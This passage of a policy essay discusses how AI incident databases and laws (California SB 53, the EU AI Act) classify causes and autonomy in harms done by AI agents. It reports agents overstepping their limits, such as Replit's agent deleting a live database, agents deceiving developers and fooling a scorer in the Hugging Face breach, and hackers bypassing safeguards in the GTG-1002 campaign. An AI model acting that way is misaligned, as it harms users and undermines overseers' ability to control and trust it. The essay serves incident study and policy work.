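The AIID already has CSET's autonomy field for some older incidents and a field for harmed parties on every record. Also recording the number of actions the AI took since the last human input would be especially informative. It would distinguish a fraudster who leaves the AI running over the weekend from one who approves every email, without requiring any judgement about blame.

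Delegated crime fits the 12 modes poorly because they describe ways an agent fails the people who use or encounter it. An agent that robs strangers as its principal wanted has not failed its principal. The study does include agents tricked by outsiders, such as a financial company's agent that exported 45,000 customer records.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* page focuses even more narrowly on harm that nobody ordered. It covers 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Twenty-five cases had elements of both.

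These scores express degrees that the MIT codes Intentional and Unintentional cannot. They also require evidence of what the agent knew, and METR cautions that public accounts often contain very little of it. METR took 18 of the 44 cases from its own evaluations, where it could read the transcripts. A language model did part of the scoring, so the finer differences between cases depend on that model's judgement.

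### Several actors in one breach

Cybersecurity analysts have long recorded more than one actor per incident. VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, is a schema for describing security breaches, best known from Verizon's annual breach report. It separately records the actors, their actions, the assets affected and the kind of damage. For each actor, it records a motive and whether the actor is external, internal or a business partner.

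Suppose a gang bribes a bank clerk to plug an infected drive into a computer. A VERIS record can list the gang as an external actor and the clerk as an internal one, and nobody has to decide which of them mainly caused the breach. The case appears under both headings on a chart of actors, so the counts can add up to more than the number of breaches.

The same structure would suit a fraudster and his AI agent, but VERIS's three groups of actors consist of people and organisations. VERIS normally records software as part of an action or as an affected asset, so an analyst would probably list the fraudster as the actor and treat the agent as his tool, much as MITRE's entry on the GTG-1002 campaign does. A database of AI incidents would have to add AI agents as another type of actor.

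Better fields would not fix the selection problems in AI incident databases. *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that the public collection of breaches that uses VERIS carries a warning that disclosure laws skew which breaches it contains.

### Two incidents under each scheme

The GTG-1002 hacking campaign and Replit's deletion of a live database are useful to compare because people ordered the first harm but not the second. *The Agent Incident Registry* and the study by Wang and colleagues each give some of the codes for the Replit incident. The remaining codes, except those in the MIT row, are inferences from the schemes' definitions and the public accounts.

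| Scheme | GTG-1002 campaign | Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|
| MIT causal codes | Human, Intentional (published) | AI, Unintentional (published) |
| Agent Incident Registry | Agent acted, semi-autonomous, misuse, realised harm (all inferred) | Semi-autonomous, realised harm (published). Agent acted, no adversary (inferred) |
| CSET fields | Autonomy1 or Autonomy2. Intended harm if "deployed" counts, otherwise not (inferred) | Autonomy1 or Autonomy2. No intended harm (inferred) |
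| CSET's six mechanisms | AI misuse, plus harm by design for the hackers' own framework (inferred) | AI failure, perhaps with a failure of human oversight (inferred) |
| GMF | Known cause: safeguards that the hackers bypassed (inferred) | Potential causes only, because the coverage doesn't establish why the agent ran the commands (inferred) |
| System, contextual and cognitive factors | Weak safeguards, a false description of the task, and a failure to recognise the attack (inferred) | Access to live data, and an error in deciding or acting. System factors unknown (inferred) |
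| Wang and colleagues' bands and modes | Probably out of scope, otherwise high autonomy (inferred) | High autonomy, insufficient control (published) |
| VERIS | External actor with a motive of espionage. Claude is not an actor (inferred) | Replit as a business partner, acting in error. Its agent is not an actor (inferred) |

The registry lists the same role, autonomy and outcome for the two incidents. Only the trigger differs, with misuse in one case and no adversary in the other. The MIT codes differ on both axes and do not show that an agent carried out the harmful steps in each incident.

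The autonomy codes for the hacking campaign are the least certain. Semi-autonomous fits better than approval-gated because Claude worked for hours between approvals, and the registry's rule is to choose the highest level of independence in the event. However, the operators had to approve each escalation, which resembles the approval-gated level.

CSET's scheme has no such rule. Claude's unsupervised work would be Autonomy1, and any work the operators watched live would be Autonomy2. The points where the operators read Claude's findings and chose to proceed look like Autonomy3. An annotator would need a record of who was watching, and when, to choose between Autonomy1 and Autonomy2.

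## Whether to keep a single main-cause label

The schemes with separate fields describe a delegated crime better than the MIT codes do, but they cover far fewer incidents, and many of their fields are blank. Whether the AI Incident Tracker should keep its single main-cause label depends on what people use the data for. Someone following trends needs categories that mean the same thing every year. An investigator trying to prevent a repeat needs to know everything that contributed to the harm, and a regulator needs a rule for which events companies must report.

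### California's reporting rule

California's SB 53 shows how lawmakers have handled cause in such a rule. It requires developers of the largest AI models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

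- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

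A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

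This wording avoids some of the problems with the MIT codes. A person and an AI system can both contribute materially to the same harm, so nobody has to rank them. Comparing the conduct with a human crime also avoids the question of whether software can commit theft. But it doesn't entirely remove the problem of intent, because theft and extortion usually depend on what the offender meant to do. An official would still have to decide what the hypothetical human intended.

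### Whether a delegated attack would qualify

SB 53 has no exception for harm that a person ordered. Suppose a gang tells an agent built on one of these models to extort money from banks, then leaves it alone, and the agent does $2 billion of damage. That would probably be a critical safety incident. If the gang instead reads the agent's findings and approves every break-in, there is arguably meaningful human oversight, and the developer may not have to report the same damage. It could have to report the attack only if bypassing its safeguards counted as the model "evading" its control, which is a strained interpretation when the gang did the bypassing.

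Both attacks would probably have the MIT causal codes Human and Intentional. Those codes do not record how much the agent did unsupervised, which is the difference that matters under SB 53.

The law doesn't define "meaningful", and real cases could be hard to judge. In the GTG-1002 campaign, an operator spent as little as two minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude one to four hours. One could call that review a formality, or call it meaningful because the operator could have stopped the attack. The campaign's known damage was far below the threshold in any case.

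"Loss of control" is also undefined. Suppose an agent carries out a ransomware attack for a criminal, a hospital's systems go down and one patient dies. One death is too few to count as a catastrophic risk, so the developer would have to report the attack only if it were a loss of control. That is unclear, because the criminal controlled the agent but the developer did not. The MIT intent axis similarly does not specify whose goal matters.

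Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI might not have been legally required to report the Hugging Face breach, which nobody had ordered. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. They thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, in an evaluation that was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was that the breach showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

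Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents were trying to fool the scorer, which strengthens the argument for deception but not for catastrophic risk. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, had already told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the gap in the law a mistake, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

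Arnold and Llerena object to making reporting depend on facts that only an investigation can establish. They argue that loss of control or deception should be enough to require a report, but that surprising events, signs of advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and failures of safeguards should also qualify. This is a good argument against using any causal code as a reporting trigger, because a company that was unsure what caused an incident could avoid reporting it.

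OpenAI has proposed a change based on conduct. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's request that developers monitor models for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The proposal would cover the Hugging Face breach but not a criminal's use of a released agent, because OpenAI limited it to models in training or evaluation.

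### The European rule

The EU's AI Act classifies incidents mainly by the harm they cause. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't mention intent or human oversight. The reporting deadlines in Article 73 also depend on the harm, with two days for the disruption of infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for anything else.

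The table applies both definitions to five cases. Except for the answer for Hugging Face under the Californian definition, the answers are inferences based on the assumption that the developer and its model fall under each law.

| Case | Critical safety incident in California? | Serious incident in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| An unsupervised agent does $2 billion of damage for a gang | Probably | Yes |
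| The same attack, with a person approving each break-in | Probably not | Yes |
| A delegated ransomware attack leads to one patient's death | Only if it counts as loss of control | Yes |
| The invented pension fraud | No, because the damage is too small | Probably not |
| The Hugging Face breach | No, according to a state official | Only if the harm to property or rights was serious enough |

That assumption matters for the European column because Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category based largely on a system's intended use, and a general-purpose coding agent may not qualify. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

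Neither law requires anyone to name a main cause, but categories become important once the reports arrive. SB 53's reporting form only has to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send legislators an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the categories in that summary may largely determine what outsiders learn. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

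### What investigators need

People who investigate incidents have little use for a single cause. Arnold and Llerena list what they would want to know about the Hugging Face breach, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, whether there had been similar incidents and how OpenAI detected this one. Each answer could reveal a contributing cause with its own remedy.

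Official reporting forms cover causes in varying detail. In the European Commission's template, the initial report includes the question "What went wrong with the system?" and the likely cause, while the final report gives the definitive root causes. For a delegated crime, the answer to that question may be that nothing went wrong, because the agent did as it was told. The OECD's framework covers whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and has separate categories for intentional misuse, human error and overreliance on AI. A company could use it to report a delegated crime as intentional misuse and still record the AI as a direct cause.

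*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes a field called "Incident cause(s)" for root causes and contributing factors. Agarwal and Nene found no equivalent among the basic fields of the AIID or AIAAIC, although some AIID incidents have causes recorded under the optional GMF taxonomy. Their list of causes for telecoms and energy systems covers misconfigured AI, missed maintenance, security vulnerabilities and human error, but it has no entry for a person who uses a working system to do harm. Allowing several causes therefore helps only if the list includes the relevant ones.

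Security researchers go further and keep causes in separate records. In the taxonomy from *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024), one vulnerability can lead to several incidents and one incident can result from several vulnerabilities. The taxonomy became the basis for a reporting standard at ETSI, a European standards body. If many criminals got around the same safeguard, an investigator could find all their crimes through one record. The disadvantage is that reviewing and labelling incidents could take a lot of resources, according to Bieringer and colleagues, who found ChatGPT of limited use for it. Their definition also requires an attack on the AI system itself, so it would exclude an agent that robs people when nobody has tampered with it.

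### The case for one label

A single label gives totals that add up to 100%. If coders could name several causes, a chart might show that people contributed to 70% of incidents and AI systems to 80%. Both figures could be right, but many readers would wonder why they add up to 150%, and a journalist short of space might quote only the figure that sounded worse.

A single main-cause label also leaves few blanks. Only eight of the 988 coded incidents on the AIID's page are coded Other for entity, whereas the Agent Incident Registry's more detailed fields are often empty. Paeth and colleagues warn that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps, because companies may not have kept the relevant logs, or someone may have destroyed them. However, when a model has to choose a code, its choice can hide a gap in the evidence that a blank would show researchers.

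Continuity is a better argument for keeping the label. Sidhu and colleagues ask how categories can stay meaningful as technology changes without constant revisions that make years impossible to compare. Their example is a taxonomy based on the AI methods in use before transformers (the design behind today's language models), which would now put most incidents under "other". "Human" and "AI" won't go out of date like that. But the label will be stable only if the rule for delegated crime is, and the tracker has not published such a rule. The tracker's planned reclassification of old incidents will also change some codes.

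Some people may prefer a single Human label for moral reasons. If a database named AI as the cause of a fraud, readers might blame the software instead of the fraudster. John Lindsay, who spoke for OpenAI at a California hearing, told legislators that a model's ability to automate an attack does not mean that the model "has human intent or independently chooses a target", according to a CalMatters transcript. He added that a capable system can carry out an attack from start to finish once someone gives it an objective.

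Naming the agent as well would not excuse the person who gave it that objective. A Human label doesn't specify which person it means, so it can also draw attention away from others, such as developers whose safeguards failed. Companies that sell AI agents benefit from a label that readers will take to mean the customer. The concern about excusing people therefore justifies recording what each person did, but it is a weak reason to leave out what the agent did.

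### The case against one label

The main objection to a single main-cause label is that coders have to rank two real causes without a rule. Defenders of the label can reply that the tracker should write one, for instance that the cause is Human whenever a person ordered the harm. The tracker should do this whatever else it changes, because it would make the codes more consistent. But the codes still wouldn't show how much of the crime people had delegated to agents.

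Another objection is that a single label removes the details people need to choose remedies. The AIID keeps the original reports, however, so any researcher can go back and code whatever the label omits. This is a fairly strong reply, especially now that language models can read thousands of reports cheaply. But every team would define autonomy in its own way, so their figures would not be comparable, and comparability is the main reason to have a shared label.

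The AIID hosts several taxonomies. Sidhu and colleagues trace this to a 2021 post by McGregor, who assumed that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently. They add that competing definitions of an incident cause friction because definitions determine legal duties, whereas several taxonomies can coexist because they are used to answer different questions. For instance, one can cover the technical failure and another the type of harm.

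Hosting several taxonomies together works less well for delegated crime, where reasonable people disagree about a single field in one taxonomy. CSET's harm categories do not help a reader interpret the MIT codes. To represent both views, the AIID would need to publish two sets of entity codes, one from coders who attribute delegated crime to people and one from coders who attribute it to AI. Better definitions can reduce such disagreements but not eliminate them. Paeth and colleagues found that CSET's annotators still disagreed after repeated revisions, partly because their cultural and personal experiences differed.

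### Adding a value for both

Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether categories can be mutually exclusive and cover every case without becoming too coarse to be useful. The entity axis could easily meet the first two conditions if coders answered yes or no to whether a human contributed and whether an AI system contributed. Every incident would then fit exactly one of four categories: human only, AI only, both or neither.

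If any contribution counted as a cause, nearly every incident would be labeled "both", because the AIID accepts an event only if an AI system is implicated, and somebody chose to build and use that system. A robotaxi collision and a deepfake scam would then go in the same category as a delegated fraud.

A "both" value needs stricter criteria to be useful. Coders could choose it only when a person sought the harm and an AI system also chose or carried out consequential steps without approval for each one. The pension fraud and much of the GTG-1002 campaign would then qualify, but a robotaxi collision or a forged photograph would not. But adding more parties would quickly make the list unwieldy. Separate yes-or-no answers for the user, the developer, the agent and an outside attacker would produce 16 combinations, many of them nearly empty.

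Coders would still make only one choice per incident, so the extra work would be small. The disadvantage is that the Human and AI totals would fall in the year the new value was added, even if the kinds of incidents occurring had not changed. To measure this effect, researchers could code a sample of incidents under both systems. With 200 randomly chosen incidents, they could estimate a category that makes up 5% of the database to within about three percentage points. That precision would be enough to correct the large totals but not to study delegated crime itself.

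### Scores, flags and an autonomy field

In its June 2026 report, the MIT AI Risk Initiative suggested scoring how relevant each category is to an incident. It used the seven risk domains as its example, but the same method could apply to causes. A model might score the pension fraud 0.9 for Human and 0.9 for AI.

The tracker now makes five choices per incident under the MIT taxonomies: entity, intent, timing, domain and subdomain. Scoring every value instead would take 40 numbers per incident, raising the total for 1,600 incidents from 8,000 judgements to 64,000. A language model could produce these easily, but people would have trouble checking them. The pilot's reviewers already struggled to agree on severity ratings, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that language models tend to cluster their ratings in a narrow band.

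Scores are also hard to interpret. A 0.5 for AI could mean that AI was half the cause, or that the scoring model put the chance that AI contributed at all at 50%. If the scores had to add up to 1, a higher score for the agent would mean a lower one for the fraudster, so coders would again have to weigh one against the other. Anyone counting incidents by cause would also have to pick a cut-off, and that choice could change the totals.

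Adding a "contested" flag, like the one in the Agent Incident Registry, would take much less work. Coders would keep the old label and mark cases where another value is defensible, so researchers could give a range for each total. But unless coders also gave a reason for the flag, a delegated crime would look the same as an accident described in a vague news report.

An autonomy field would identify delegated crimes more directly. A broad version could record whether a person directed each consequential step, approved some of them, left the agent to work alone, or whether this is unknown. Wang and colleagues' two coders agreed almost perfectly on a similar but simpler distinction. Combined with the labels Human and Intentional, the field would distinguish the GTG-1002 campaign from a hack in which the AI wrote one script. It would also give regulators some of the information they need to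 judge whether there was meaningful human oversight.

| Option | Extra work for coders | What it would recover | What it would leave unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance scores | 40 scores instead of five choices | Secondary causes and overlapping domains | What a middling score means |
| A "both" value | Almost none for new incidents, but old ones need recoding | A count of crimes that people and agents committed together | How much each of them did |
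| A contested flag | One yes-or-no judgement | A range for each total | Why a case is contested |
| An autonomy field | One judgement, often from thin sources | How much the agent did without a person | Whose goal the intent code refers to |

The best option is probably to keep the old label and add an autonomy field and a contested flag. This would preserve the existing totals and add only two judgements per incident. Relevance scores make more sense for domains than for causes, because an incident can plainly be both a fraud and a privacy breach. If the tracker could change only the entity axis, a "both" value would be the best choice.

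None of these options would settle how to code intent in cases like the Hugging Face breach. The definition of intent needs a sentence specifying whose goal counts, or coders need separate fields for what the principal wanted and what the agent took into account in its plan. The second field would often be blank, because news reports rarely include an agent's reasoning.

The planned reclassification is a good time to make these changes, since the model will have to reread every report anyway. Many older incidents would be labeled "unknown" for autonomy, and any chart would have to show that group separately for the first few years. Otherwise, better reporting about agents could look like a rise in their autonomy.
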